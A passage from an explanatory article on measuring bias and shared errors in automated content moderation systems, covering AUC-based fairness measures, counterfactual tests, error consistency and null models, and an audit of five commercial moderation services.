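| About others | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.5 and 0.8 |

The AUC is 1 both for posts about the group and for posts about others, because in each set both abusive posts score higher than both permitted ones. Yet no single threshold separates the abusive posts from the permitted ones across all eight, because any threshold low enough to catch the abusive post at 0.5 also removes the permitted post at 0.6.

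Two cross-group AUCs expose this problem. One compares permitted posts about the group with abusive posts about others. Three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so this AUC is 0.75, and the low value is a warning of false positives for the group. The other compares permitted posts about others with abusive posts about the group, and a low value would be a warning of false negatives. Here it is 1. (Borkan and colleagues call them BPSN and BNSP, for "background positive, subgroup negative" and the reverse, where "positive" means abusive.)

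The measures were applied to two versions of Perspective's toxicity model, using simple template sentences. The first version had an AUC of 0.98 when both the harmless and the abusive sentences contained "homosexual", but only 0.43 when harmless sentences with that word were compared with abusive sentences about others. In the second comparison, the model rated the harmless sentences as more toxic more often than not. The sixth version, trained with additional harmless examples, raised the AUC for that comparison to 0.91.

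A moderator can rank posts almost perfectly and still score one group higher throughout. To detect this, Borkan and colleagues compare permitted posts with permitted posts, and abusive posts with abusive ones:

Average equality gap = ½ − P(a post about others scores higher than a post about the group)

A gap of 0 means posts about the group tend to score neither higher nor lower than other posts, and a gap of 0.5 means they always score higher. In the table of eight posts, the gap is 0.5 for permitted posts and 0.25 for abusive ones. For harmless sentences with "homosexual", it fell only from 0.50 to 0.45 between the two versions of Perspective, so most of the upward shift remained even though the ranking had improved greatly. Whether this shift harms anyone depends on the threshold. The measures can also miss bias. In one of Borkan and colleagues' simulations, a group's scores had the same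 average as everyone else's but were more spread out, and none of the measures detected the difference.

AUCs can't replace error rates, because users experience decisions made at a single threshold. In their 2025 audit, Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective had an AUC of 0.83 on a dataset of implicit hate speech but missed 75% of the hateful posts at the threshold they used.

### Why pinned AUC fell out of favour

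Dixon and colleagues had earlier proposed a single number for each group, the pinned AUC. To calculate it, an auditor mixes posts about the group with an equal number drawn at random from the whole test set, then computes the AUC of the mixture.

The inventors of pinned AUC later criticised it in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019). They randomly deleted half of the harmless sentences containing "gay" from a balanced test set. The pinned AUC for an unchanged Perspective model rose from 0.87 to 0.91, as if the model had become less biased.

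This happens because pinned AUC is a weighted average of four AUCs, one within each set of posts and two that compare posts across the sets. The weights depend on how many permitted and abusive posts each set contains. With equal numbers of all four kinds of post, each AUC has a weight of 25%. If the random half consists of the posts about others, the eight posts above then give a pinned AUC of 0.94. If three quarters of the posts about the group were abusive, with the same pattern of scores, the weight of the faulty comparison would drop to 13% and the pinned AUC would rise to 0.97.

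Hartmann and colleagues still used pinned AUC, but they avoided this distortion by balancing hateful and harmless posts within each group. Even then, an auditor can't tell from a low value whether the group is over-moderated or under-moderated.

### Changing only the group

Different groups appear in different kinds of posts, so a gap in error rates may partly reflect how difficult the posts are. A counterfactual test avoids this by changing only the group named in a sentence. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, gave the example of a toxicity model that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2% likely. They defined the counterfactual token fairness gap of a sentence x as follows:

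Gap(x) = the average of |score(x) − score(x′)| over all swapped versions x′

With that one swap, the gap is 0.96. If a second swap scored 0.38, its gap would be 0.60 and the average gap would be 0.78. Because the formula ignores the sign of each difference, it doesn't show which group scores higher. Hartmann and colleagues kept the sign and compared each marginalised group with a dominant one, but positive and negative differences can then cancel out in the average.

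Some swaps ought to change the score. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult but "That's so straight" isn't, so a moderator that scored them the same would be wrong. Garg and colleagues therefore concentrated on non-toxic comments, where they expected fewer such cases. Other comparisons require changing more than one word, as with "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple".

Passing the counterfactual test doesn't guarantee equal error rates. Suppose a moderator removes every post that mentions terrorism, whichever religion the post names. Swapping "Muslims" for "Christians" never changes its decision, but if permitted posts about Muslims mention terrorism more often, it will wrongly remove a larger share of them. Conversely, a moderator could classify every real post in a test set correctly and still fail the counterfactual test on swapped sentences that aren't in the set.

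### Measuring bias against speakers

Bias based on who wrote a post is harder to test for because moderators and researchers often don't know who the writer is. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by adding signs of the speaker's identity to existing sentences. They tested four language models, three of them large, with five linguistic identities, and counted how often a model changed its verdict on whether a sentence was hateful. Dialect changed more verdicts than an explicit statement of who was speaking, and larger models changed their verdicts less often.

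An earlier version, by Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024), gives detailed figures for four language models. The researchers started with 3,000 sentences, 600 of them hateful. For the explicit test, they put phrases such as "The Indian person said" before each sentence. For the dialect test, they had a small Llama model rewrite each sentence in British, Indian, Singaporean, Jamaican or African-American English. The table shows the lowest and highest flip rates across the five identities.

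| Model | Speaker's identity stated | Sentence rewritten in dialect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 1.8–2.3% | 7.7–10.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 3.0–3.7% | 8.9–12.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 9.5–13.3% | 20.0–23.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.4–24.0% | 12.1–15.3% |

GPT-4-turbo had classified 99% of the original sentences correctly, so a standard accuracy test would have missed its sensitivity to dialect. But a flip isn't necessarily an error. In one example, the rewriting model turned a wish to shoot children into a British sentence about giving them a "bashing", which changes the threat as well as the dialect. The rewriting model also returned an apology instead of a rewrite for 372 of the 15,000 sentences. If the researchers left those apologies in, they could account for up to 2.5 percentage points of the average flip rate, or about a quarter of GPT-4-turbo's average in the dialect test. The rest would still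 be well above its 2% for explicit statements.

Flip rates alone don't show group bias. GPT-4-turbo flipped more often for British English (10.5%) than for African-American English (8.5%), which looks more like general instability than bias against a marginalised dialect. The direction of the flips is more informative. Sentences that the models had originally accepted were more likely to be relabelled "hateful" with African-American or Jamaican markers than with the others. But the 2024 version of the paper is inconsistent about the overall direction. Its introduction describes more flips among non-hateful sentences, while its results section describes hateful sentences becoming acceptable in most models. Auditors should therefore report flips towards removal and flips towards acceptance separately.

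### When fair measures conflict

Calibration is another common standard. Among posts that score 0.7, about 70% should break the rules, whichever group they concern. Calibration conflicts with equal error rates when groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of posts that break the rules. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a version of this for average scores. A calibrated model can give both groups the same average score among permitted posts and the same average score among forbidden posts only if the groups' base rates are equal or the model predicts perfectly.

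Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, which examines predictions of reoffending, derived the conflict for decisions made with a threshold. If p is the base rate, PPV the precision (the share of removed posts that broke the rules) and FNR the false negative rate, then:

FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

Borkan and colleagues' dataset shows how large the effect could be. Crowdworkers marked 8.00% of all its comments as toxic, but 28.38% of those that referred to gay people. A moderator with a precision of 80% and a false negative rate of 20% for both groups of comments would have a false positive rate of 1.7% for all comments and 7.9% for those about gay people. If its false positive rate were instead 1.7% for both, and its false negative rate stayed at 20%, its precision for comments about gay people would be about 95%.

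More accuracy testing can't settle which kind of equality a platform should choose. The false positive rate is more relevant to people who fear losing permitted posts, and a gap in that rate can still harm them even if it is mathematically unavoidable. The formula also means that shared bias doesn't prove a shared source. If two moderators each have equal precision and equal false negative rates across groups, both will have a higher false positive rate for the group with the higher base rate, even if they have no data or components in common.

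### Can the labels be trusted?

All these measures except the counterfactual gap and the flip rate assume that the labels are right. Suppose a speaker group writes 1,000 posts that the rules allow, but annotators mark 200 of them as abusive. A moderator that flags the same 200 has a measured false positive rate of 0%, because it keeps all 800 posts labelled as permitted, but its true rate is 20%. A better moderator that keeps all 1,000 posts would appear to miss 200 abusive posts. The biased moderator can even satisfy equalised odds, because any moderator that reproduces the labels perfectly does so.

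Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that their measures need reliable labels. Hartmann and colleagues tested this assumption by rereading a sample of the five services' apparent errors. "Hate" made up 2% to 13% of the reasons they assigned to supposed false positives, depending on the service, and "no hate" made up 7% to 12% for supposed false negatives. In those cases the coders agreed with the service rather than the label. But they reread only posts where the service and the label disagreed, so they couldn't find posts that both had got wrong, which are the errors a bias shared with annotators would produce.

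One response is to recruit annotators from the group concerned, who are more likely to recognise a reclaimed slur or a coded insult. Sap and colleagues found in an experiment that people label a tweet differently when they know the speaker's likely dialect or race. Suppose outsiders mark 200 of 1,000 posts as abusive, and insiders mark only 50 of those 200 and no others. A moderator that flags the same 200 posts as the outsiders has a false positive rate of 0% by the outsiders' labels and 15.8% (150 out of 950) by the insiders'. But members of a group disagree among themselves, and when a member of one group posts about another, it isn't obvious which group's members should label the post.

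Auditors can also report disagreement instead of reducing it to a majority vote. They might give separate error rates for each group of annotators, as in this example, or for unanimous and disputed posts. This shows how much a finding depends on who did the labelling, but not who was right. Restricting a test to posts that all annotators agree on, as Hartmann and colleagues did for some of their tests, removes many doubtful labels, but also many of the difficult posts on which moderators may differ most. It also keeps any mistakes that all the annotators made.

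The third response is to label posts according to a written policy instead of asking people whether they find them offensive. For part of their data, Proebsting and colleagues used film age ratings as an outside standard, treating a plot summary as permitted if the film was rated suitable for 13-year-olds. This avoids new labelling, but it can't show which summaries should be prohibited, because a film for adults can have a harmless summary. The people who rated the films may also have been biased.

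A platform's own rules are a better standard for judging whether its moderator made an error, although people still have to interpret them. But measuring errors against the rules doesn't show whether the rules are fair. If a platform bans every slur, removing a post that uses a reclaimed slur is correct under its policy, so the moderator's false positive rate for such posts is zero by definition, no matter how many it removes.

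## How can shared error be told apart from ordinary agreement?

Once an auditor has decided which labels to trust, they can count how often two moderators make the same decision. This rate is nearly always high, because accurate moderators agree mostly because both are right. If two moderators each judge 90% of posts correctly and their errors are independent, both are right on about 81% of posts and both are wrong on about 1%, so they agree on about 82%. At 99% accuracy, they agree on about 98%. Even if two moderators with 90% accuracy never make the same mistake, they agree on about 80% of posts.

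### Correcting for accuracy

Jacob Cohen introduced a statistic called kappa in 1960 to compare two people who sort the same items into categories. It subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (A − E) ÷ (1 − E)

A is the observed share of items on which the two agree, and E is the share expected if they were independent. A kappa of 1 means they always agree, 0 means they agree as often as chance predicts, and a negative value means they agree less often.

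Kappa can still be high when two moderators are accurate but have no tendency to err together. Suppose a test contains 1,000 permitted and 1,000 forbidden posts, and each moderator classifies 90% of each kind correctly, with independent errors. Each removes half of the posts, and two moderators that removed half at random would agree 50% of the time. These two agree 82% of the time, so kappa is 0.64. The agreement beyond chance comes entirely from both moderators' ability to tell forbidden posts from permitted ones.

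*Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compared image-recognition networks with people, offered a remedy called error consistency. It uses the same formula, but asks whether each answer was right or wrong instead of which answer it was. If the two error rates are e₁ and e₂, the expected agreement becomes:

E = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂

In the test with 2,000 posts, E is now 82%, the same as the observed agreement, so error consistency is 0.

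Two moderators that do err together might each wrongly remove 100 of the same 1,000 permitted posts, including 40 that both remove. Exactly one is then wrong about 120 posts, and both are right about 840. They agree about 88% of posts but would agree about 82% on average if their errors were independent, which gives an error consistency of 0.33. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, proved that when two classifiers are equally accurate, this number can be read as a rate of copying. An auditor would expect a value of 0.33 if one moderator copied a third of the other's answers and worked independently on the rest. Shared training data or another common cause can produce the same value without any copying.

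Another option is to mark each post 1 if a moderator is wrong about it and 0 if it is right, then correlate the two lists. With J as the joint error rate, the correlation is:

r = (J − e₁e₂) ÷ √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

This also gives 0.33, and it always equals error consistency when the two error rates are equal. The ratio of actual to expected joint errors, R, is 4, because there are 40 joint errors and we would expect 10 if the errors were independent.

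These measures can rank pairs of moderators differently, as three pairs tested on 1,000 permitted posts show:

| | 100 errors each, 40 shared | 10 errors each, 4 shared | 100 and 200 errors, 100 shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 88% | 98.8% | 90% |
| Error consistency | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Correlation of errors | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Actual ÷ expected joint errors | 4 | 40 | 5 |

In the first two pairs, each moderator shares 40% of its errors with the other. The ratio is ten times higher for the second pair only because its errors are rarer. In the third pair, the less accurate moderator repeats every error of the more accurate one, yet error consistency is well below 1, a problem Klein and colleagues warn about. The measure can reach 1 only when both error rates are equal, and if one moderator makes no errors, it is 0 however often the other errs. An auditor should therefore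 publish the individual and joint error rates next to any summary measure, so that readers can calculate the other measures.

Permitted and forbidden posts also need separate calculations. Suppose half of all posts are permitted, and two strict moderators each wrongly remove 20% of the permitted posts, independently, and miss no forbidden ones. Each moderator is wrong on 10% of all posts, so independence predicts that both will be wrong on 1%. They are actually both wrong on 2%. The actual rate is twice the predicted rate only because both moderators are strict, and among permitted posts alone the two rates are equal, at 4%.

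### Three or more moderators

Averaging over pairs can hide whether all the moderators wrongly remove the same posts, which matters most to a user looking for somewhere to post. Suppose three moderators each wrongly remove 100 of 1,000 permitted posts, and each pair shares a different set of 50 errors. If their errors were independent, each pair would be expected to share only 10, so every pair has a ratio of 5. Yet no post is removed by all three.

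Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, therefore looked at all the systems at once. They set out the results in a "failure matrix", with a row for each item, a column for each system, and a 1 wherever the system was wrong. A row of 1s is a systemic failure. They counted how many rows had no failures, one failure and so on, then compared these counts with what independent systems with the same error rates would produce. (The number of failures would follow a Poisson-binomial distribution, which is like counting heads from several coins with different biases.)

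Their main data came from an earlier audit of nine commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Baidu. Three systems recognised emotions in faces, three recognised spoken commands and three classified the sentiment of reviews. In all 11 datasets, the three systems were all wrong, and all right, more often than they would be if their errors were independent. None of the systems was moderating posts. The closest task was sentiment analysis, in which a service reads a short text and chooses between two answers. Multiplying the services' error rates gives the expected figures below.

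| Reviews | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong | Expected if independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 7.8%, 9.5%, 12.2% | 3.9% | 0.09% | 43 |
| Takeaway food | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 6.5% | 0.30% | 22 |
| Yelp | 4.3%, 11.1%, 48.6% | 2.1% | 0.23% | 9 |
| IMDB | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 4.3% | 1.44% | 3 |

For online shopping, half of the best service's errors were also made by both competitors. The share was lower for Yelp and IMDB, where the weakest service did little better than chance and so had less in common with the others.

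Toups and colleagues also followed the services from 2020 to 2022. Items that both competitors also got wrong made up 27% of the errors a service could have corrected, but only about 10% of the errors it did correct when it improved. In one year, Amazon's service became more accurate on takeaway reviews and fixed 78 systemic failures but created 78 new ones. If moderation services behave similarly, a vendor can truthfully report better accuracy while the number of posts that every service misjudges stays the same.

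### Measures built for multiple-choice questions

Kim and colleagues measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For keep-or-remove decisions, this rate is always 100%, even if the moderators are independent, because only one wrong answer is possible. The measure is informative only if the platform has more than two actions. With three actions, such as keeping, labelling and removing, two moderators that err at random would choose the same wrong action half of the time.

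Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a more general measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). It uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not just its final choice. The formula is again (A − E) ÷ (1 − E), with new definitions of A and E:

A = the average over items of Σ p₁(option) × p₂(option)

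E = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × the average of 1 ÷ (number of options − 1)

Here p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. A is how often the models would agree if each picked its answers at random according to its own probabilities.

One of Goel and colleagues' examples can be adapted to moderation. Two moderators judge two posts, one permitted and one forbidden, and both keep both posts. The first moderator gives "keep" a probability of 0.9 for the permitted post and 0.8 for the forbidden one, while the second gives 0.7 and 0.6. Both are right about the permitted post and wrong about the forbidden one, so error consistency is 1. CAPA is only 0.21 (A = 0.61, E = 0.505) because the second moderator is much less certain.

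If the probabilities aren't available, CAPA treats each model's choice as certain. With only two options, it is then the same as error consistency, so it gives no extra information to an auditor who can see only whether a post stayed up. CAPA can also be misleading when scores are available. If two copies of the same moderator give the correct decision a probability of 0.6 on every post, A and E are both 0.52, so CAPA is 0, as if the copies were independent. Auditors should check that a service's scores are calibrated before using them as probabilities.

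Goel and colleagues used this measure to compare 130 language models on multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its band. Mistakes were more similar among the more accurate models. The researchers also checked whether difficult questions could explain this trend, and found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. But the check did not change the baseline, and E is still calculated as if every question were equally difficult.

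### Does difficulty explain the overlap?

Return to the moderators that each wrongly remove 100 of 1,000 permitted posts, 40 of them in common. Suppose that 200 of the posts name a minority, and that each moderator removes 40% of those (80 posts) and 2.5% of the other 800 (20 posts). If their errors are independent within each set of posts, the expected number of joint errors is:

(0.4 × 0.4 × 200) + (0.025 × 0.025 × 800) = 32 + 0.5 = 32.5

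The moderators make 40 joint errors. The simple null model, which ignores what the posts are about, predicts 10, and the second null model predicts 32.5. The excess therefore falls from 30 to 7.5, and the ratio of observed to predicted joint errors falls from 4 to 1.23. Allowing for the two sets' different error rates lowers the correlation between the moderators' errors from 0.33 to 0.11.

Each moderator removes permitted posts about the minority at 16 times the rate of other permitted posts. A statistician could take this to mean that posts about the minority are hard to judge, and attribute three quarters of the excess to difficulty. But if both moderators remove these posts because they react to the group's name, the "difficulty" is the shared bias itself, and the second null model subtracts the bias the auditor was looking for.

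The null model with a baseline of 10 tests whether both moderators misjudge the same posts more often than their error rates imply. The one with a baseline of 32.5 tests whether the moderators have anything in common besides being harsh on posts about the minority. If they have nothing else in common, fixing that harshness would bring the overlap down to what independence predicts.

*Picking on the Same Person* makes a similar distinction by calculating one ratio for individuals and another for groups. The group ratio replaces the actual joint errors with those expected from each group's error rates. In the invented example, the individual ratio is 4 and the group ratio is 32.5 ÷ 10, or 3.25, so the group accounts for most of the overlap. In the paper's experiments on census data, the group ratios for race were close to 1 and the individual ratios were higher, so racial differences in error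 rates explained little of why the models failed the same people.

Toups and colleagues tried a null model in which a fraction α of items is hard for every system. A system with an overall error rate of f errs at these rates:

- **Hard items:** (1 + Δ) × f
- **Easy items:** (1 − αΔ ÷ (1 − α)) × f

The best-fitting values for the commercial services were mostly 0.2 or 0.3 for α and between 1 and 4 for Δ. With an α of 0.2, a Δ of 3 and an overall error rate of 10%, the error rates are 40% on hard items and 2.5% on easy ones, the same as in the example with 1,000 posts. An auditor who saw the moderators' errors but not the posts couldn't tell whether the 200 hard posts were blurry screenshots or posts about a minority.

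Toups and colleagues kept simple independence as their main baseline because what is hard for one kind of model or person may be easy for another, so any correction for difficulty depends on whose difficulty it is. They also point out that someone whom every system fails suffers the same harm whatever the cause. But simple independence isn't neutral either, because it counts all joint errors beyond the predicted 10 as evidence of correlation, even if the posts are ambiguous to everybody.

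### How the choice of null model changes the answer

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, showed how much depends on this choice. They reanalysed two collections of answers to multiple-choice questions similar to those that Kim and colleagues had used. One covered 72 language models and 14,042 questions, the other 451 models and 11,994 questions. Their null model came from item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams. It gives the probability that model j answers item i correctly as:

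P(correct) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, and aᵢ is how strongly success on the item depends on ability. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a probability. For a model with θ = 1 and an item with a = 1, the probability of success is 84% when d = 0 and 16% when d = −2.

Jo and colleagues estimated these values from the answers, then subtracted each predicted probability of success from the actual result to get a residual. A model that fails an item has a residual of −0.84 if its predicted success rate was 84%, but only −0.16 if the rate was 16%. When two models' residuals tend to be high and low on the same items, the models agree more than ability and difficulty predict. The researchers used this leftover correlation to measure monoculture.

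They compared four null models: the two implied by the measures of Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues, a version of item response theory in which all items were equally difficult, and the full version, in which difficulty varied. Under the first three, the language models were strongly correlated. Letting difficulty vary reduced the correlation substantially in both collections, and for some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

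This doesn't prove that the earlier findings were false alarms. The researchers had no independent measure of difficulty, so they estimated it from how many models failed. A question that was easy for people but that every model got wrong because of a shared flaw would therefore count as hard.

Their second experiment tested this possibility by changing which models they analysed together. They trained 57 models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, a type of model that combines many decision trees, and the rest were of two other types. When Jo and colleagues analysed only the random forests, their errors seemed uncorrelated. As they added the other types, and then 25 simulated models that were right or wrong at random, the forests' errors began to look correlated. OpenAI's language models also looked independent when analysed alone and correlated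 once models from other companies were added.

In the extreme case, five moderators are identical, so they all get a post right or all get it wrong. An analysis of their answers alone can rate the posts they get right as extremely easy and the posts they get wrong as extremely hard. Those ratings predict every answer perfectly, which leaves no prediction errors to be correlated. If a sixth moderator with different habits is added, it gets some of the "hard" posts right and some of the "easy" ones wrong, so the ratings no longer fit all the answers. Jo and colleagues also proved that estimates of difficulty and ability are more stable when the models and items are more varied.

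Their most general theorem is that a sufficiently rich null model can explain any pattern of errors as independent. The proof treats each possible pattern of right and wrong answers as a separate type of item. The example has four types of post: 40 that both moderators always get wrong, 60 that only the first gets wrong, 60 that only the second gets wrong, and 840 that both get right. Within each type, the outcomes are certain, so one moderator's result adds no information about the other's, and the errors count as independent. With m moderators, 2ᵐ types are always enough. This model fits the data perfectly but doesn't explain why both moderators got the same 40 posts wrong. Jo and colleagues saw the same effect in practice when they increased the number of abilities in their model from 1 to 64 and the leftover correlation shrank towards zero.

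They therefore recommend choosing the null model on theoretical grounds, by deciding in advance which kinds of agreement to treat as expected, then repeating the analysis with several reasonable null models and investigating any differences. For the collection with 451 models, a null model with two kinds of ability revealed two clusters. These corresponded more closely to the models' developers than to subjects such as mathematics, so the researchers concluded that some monoculture was present. For the 72 models, all the variation lay along a single line that closely followed accuracy. The researchers couldn't tell whether those models were independent or too similar for the test to work.

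The second outcome is a serious concern for studies of content moderation, which usually compare only a few services. An auditor with two moderators has two answers for each post and must estimate two item response theory values from them, so the model could fit almost any result. Adding services helps only if they differ enough, and an auditor can't tell that in advance from the vendors' names.

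### Letting people define difficulty

An auditor can measure how difficult posts are without using the moderators' errors. Suppose ten people judge each post against the platform's rules. If all ten say a post is permitted, it isn't ambiguous to them, so ambiguity doesn't explain why a moderator removed it. If they split six to four, errors are less surprising. The auditor can then calculate the expected joint errors separately for unanimous and disputed posts.

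In the example, suppose people dispute one in five of the posts about the minority and one in five of the rest, and that within each set the moderators are no more likely to remove disputed posts than undisputed ones. Each moderator then removes 10% of the disputed posts and 10% of the undisputed ones, so the expected number of joint errors stays at 10, and difficulty for people explains none of the excess. If the disputed posts were instead exactly the 200 about the minority, the baseline of 32.5 would be easier to defend.

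Toups and colleagues tried two versions of this approach. Ten people had labelled the emotion in each of a set of photographs of faces. All three commercial services failed together more often on photographs that people disagreed about. But even on photographs with little or no disagreement, they failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent, so ambiguity was at most part of the explanation.

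Their other version used 656 images of skin lesions, two diagnostic models and two dermatologists, with biopsies providing the correct diagnoses. On the 356 images that both dermatologists diagnosed correctly, the models were wrong together almost exactly as often as they would be if their errors were independent. On the 155 that both dermatologists misdiagnosed, the models were wrong together more often than expected, but also right together more often, which the difficulty of the images alone doesn't explain. The researchers caution against generalising because only two dermatologists took part.

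Content moderation has no definitive test for whether a label is correct, and even unanimous annotators can be wrong. The result of comparing AI moderators with human annotators also depends on which people the auditor recruited, an objection Jo and colleagues raise against human baselines in general.

An auditor can also calculate the same measures for human reviewers. In the dermatology data, the two doctors' errors overlapped more than the two models' did, so a high ratio for AI moderators doesn't on its own show that they are more alike than the people they replaced.

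### Calculating the measures for each group

To find out who bears the joint errors, an auditor should calculate the measures separately for each group, using that group's own error rates. Suppose that 38 of the 40 posts that both moderators wrongly remove are about the minority:

| | About the minority | Other posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted posts | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly removed by each moderator | 80 | 20 | 100 |
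| Wrongly removed by both | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Joint error rate | 19% | 0.25% | 4% |
| Expected joint errors | 32 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Actual ÷ expected | 1.19 | 4 | 4 |
| Error consistency | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.33 |

The joint error rate, the measure closest to what users experience, is 76 times as high for posts about the minority as for posts about other subjects, and error consistency is slightly higher. The ratio makes the correlation look worse for posts about other subjects because the moderators already remove so many posts about the minority that a large overlap is unsurprising.

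Toups and colleagues found the same conflict in real data. In the photographs of faces, the difference between actual and expected joint failures grew as people disagreed more about the emotion, but the ratio of actual to expected failures was highest where people disagreed least. For the skin lesions, the researchers used the difference as their measure. The two models' joint failure rate was 8.2% above the baseline for the darkest skin tones and 1.5% below it for the lightest. The dermatologists showed no significant variation by skin tone.

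### How certain is the result?

Joint errors are rare, so a few posts can change any of these measures considerably. Klein and colleagues recommend a method called the bootstrap for calculating an interval:

1. Draw posts at random from the test set until the new sample is as large as the original, allowing the same post to appear more than once. Keep both moderators' answers to each post together.
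2. Calculate the measure for the new sample.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

For the 1,000 posts, a standard approximation to this procedure gives intervals of about 0.24 to 0.43 for error consistency and 3.2 to 5.0 for the ratio. With 100 posts and the same proportions, the interval for error consistency would be about 0.04 to 0.62. For the 200 posts about the minority, it is about −0.01 to 0.26, so on those posts alone the errors might be independent. The other 800 posts contain only two joint errors, and about 13% of the new samples would contain neither, so the ratio of 4 for those posts is very unreliable.

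An auditor can test a null model by shuffling. In each shuffle, the auditor leaves the first moderator's errors where they are, moves the second moderator's errors to randomly chosen posts, and counts how many coincide. If errors can move to any of the 1,000 posts, about 95% of shuffles produce between 5 and 15 joint errors, far below the actual 40. If errors about the minority can move only to other posts about the minority, and the rest only among the remaining posts, the range is about 26 to 39, just below the actual 40. The results are overwhelming evidence that these moderators err together, but only marginal evidence that they share anything beyond their harshness towards one group.

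The posts must also be reasonably independent. Fifty posts by the same author, or fifty versions of one template, provide much less information than fifty unrelated posts. To avoid an interval that is too narrow, the auditor can randomly draw authors or templates, with all their posts, instead of single posts. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) warns that some methods produce narrow but inaccurate intervals, and that the width also depends on how well the classifier performs and how common the category is.

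Klein and colleagues showed that researchers can easily overinterpret differences when they omit uncertainty intervals. They reanalysed a well-known comparison of 52 image-recognition models with people. They still found that people's errors resemble one another's more than they resemble the models', but every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. A ranking of moderation services by how similar their errors are would need the same check.

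As a rule of thumb, they suggest testing each classifier on at least 1,000 items, with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%. A moderator may well be more accurate than that on ordinary posts. If two moderators each wrongly remove 1% of permitted posts and their errors are independent, both should wrongly remove the same post only once in every 10,000 permitted posts. An auditor can get more errors from a smaller sample by choosing difficult posts, such as counter-speech and reclaimed slurs, but the results then apply only to posts of that kind.

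## Do deployed moderators err on the same speech?

Commercial moderation services tend to make the same kinds of mistakes about the same groups, but it is much less clear how often they err on the same posts. The 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues reports the individual error rates of five widely used services, but not their joint error rate.

### Five services on four datasets

The researchers tested Amazon Comprehend, Google's text moderation service, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective. They ran the main tests in March and April 2024 and repeated them in June and July, with consistent results. All the posts were in English and came from four datasets. The hate is mostly explicit in Civil Comments, which contains long reader comments, and in HateXplain, which contains short posts. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and ToxiGen, which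 includes machine-written sentences, focus on implicit hate. Because each service returns several scores, the researchers used the highest score among the categories that best matched each dataset's labels.

The first number in each cell is the false positive rate and the second is the false negative rate.

| | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
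| Google | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9.0% / 53.4% | 5.6% / 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

All five services had their highest false positive rate on HateXplain and missed a larger share of the hateful posts in each implicit dataset than in either explicit one. Their error rates otherwise differed widely. Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the permitted posts in ToxiGen but missed three quarters of the hateful ones. Google flagged far more posts of both kinds.

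Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. The accuracy figures for HateXplain imply that about 59% of its posts were labelled hateful, although the researchers describe every dataset as balanced. An imbalance doesn't affect the two error rates, which are calculated separately for permitted and hateful posts. OpenAI's error rates on ToxiGen would give an accuracy of 80.6% on a balanced dataset, but the listed accuracy is 70.3%, so at least one of those three figures must be wrong.

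The researchers also compared results for posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, disabled, female, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQIA+ and Muslim people. On Civil Comments, four of the five services were worst at separating hateful from permitted posts when the posts were about LGBTQIA+ or Black people. Google, the fifth, did worst on posts about disabled people. On HateXplain, however, Amazon, Google and OpenAI all did better on posts about LGBTQIA+ people than on posts about any other group. Several services can therefore all do badly on posts about a group in one kind of text but well on posts about the same group in another.

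Some of the worst results were specific to one service. Google flagged 385 of ToxiGen's 400 posts about Jewish people. Only 200 of the posts were hateful, so Google wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 permitted ones. Its pinned AUC for these posts was 49%, about the same as guessing, while OpenAI's was 86%.

### Which words cause the errors?

In a second experiment, the researchers replaced words for marginalised groups with words for dominant ones, such as "gay" with "straight". This produced 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on HateXplain. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised every service's scores on both sets of sentences, and the effect was larger than for any other group. The word "gay" raised scores by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

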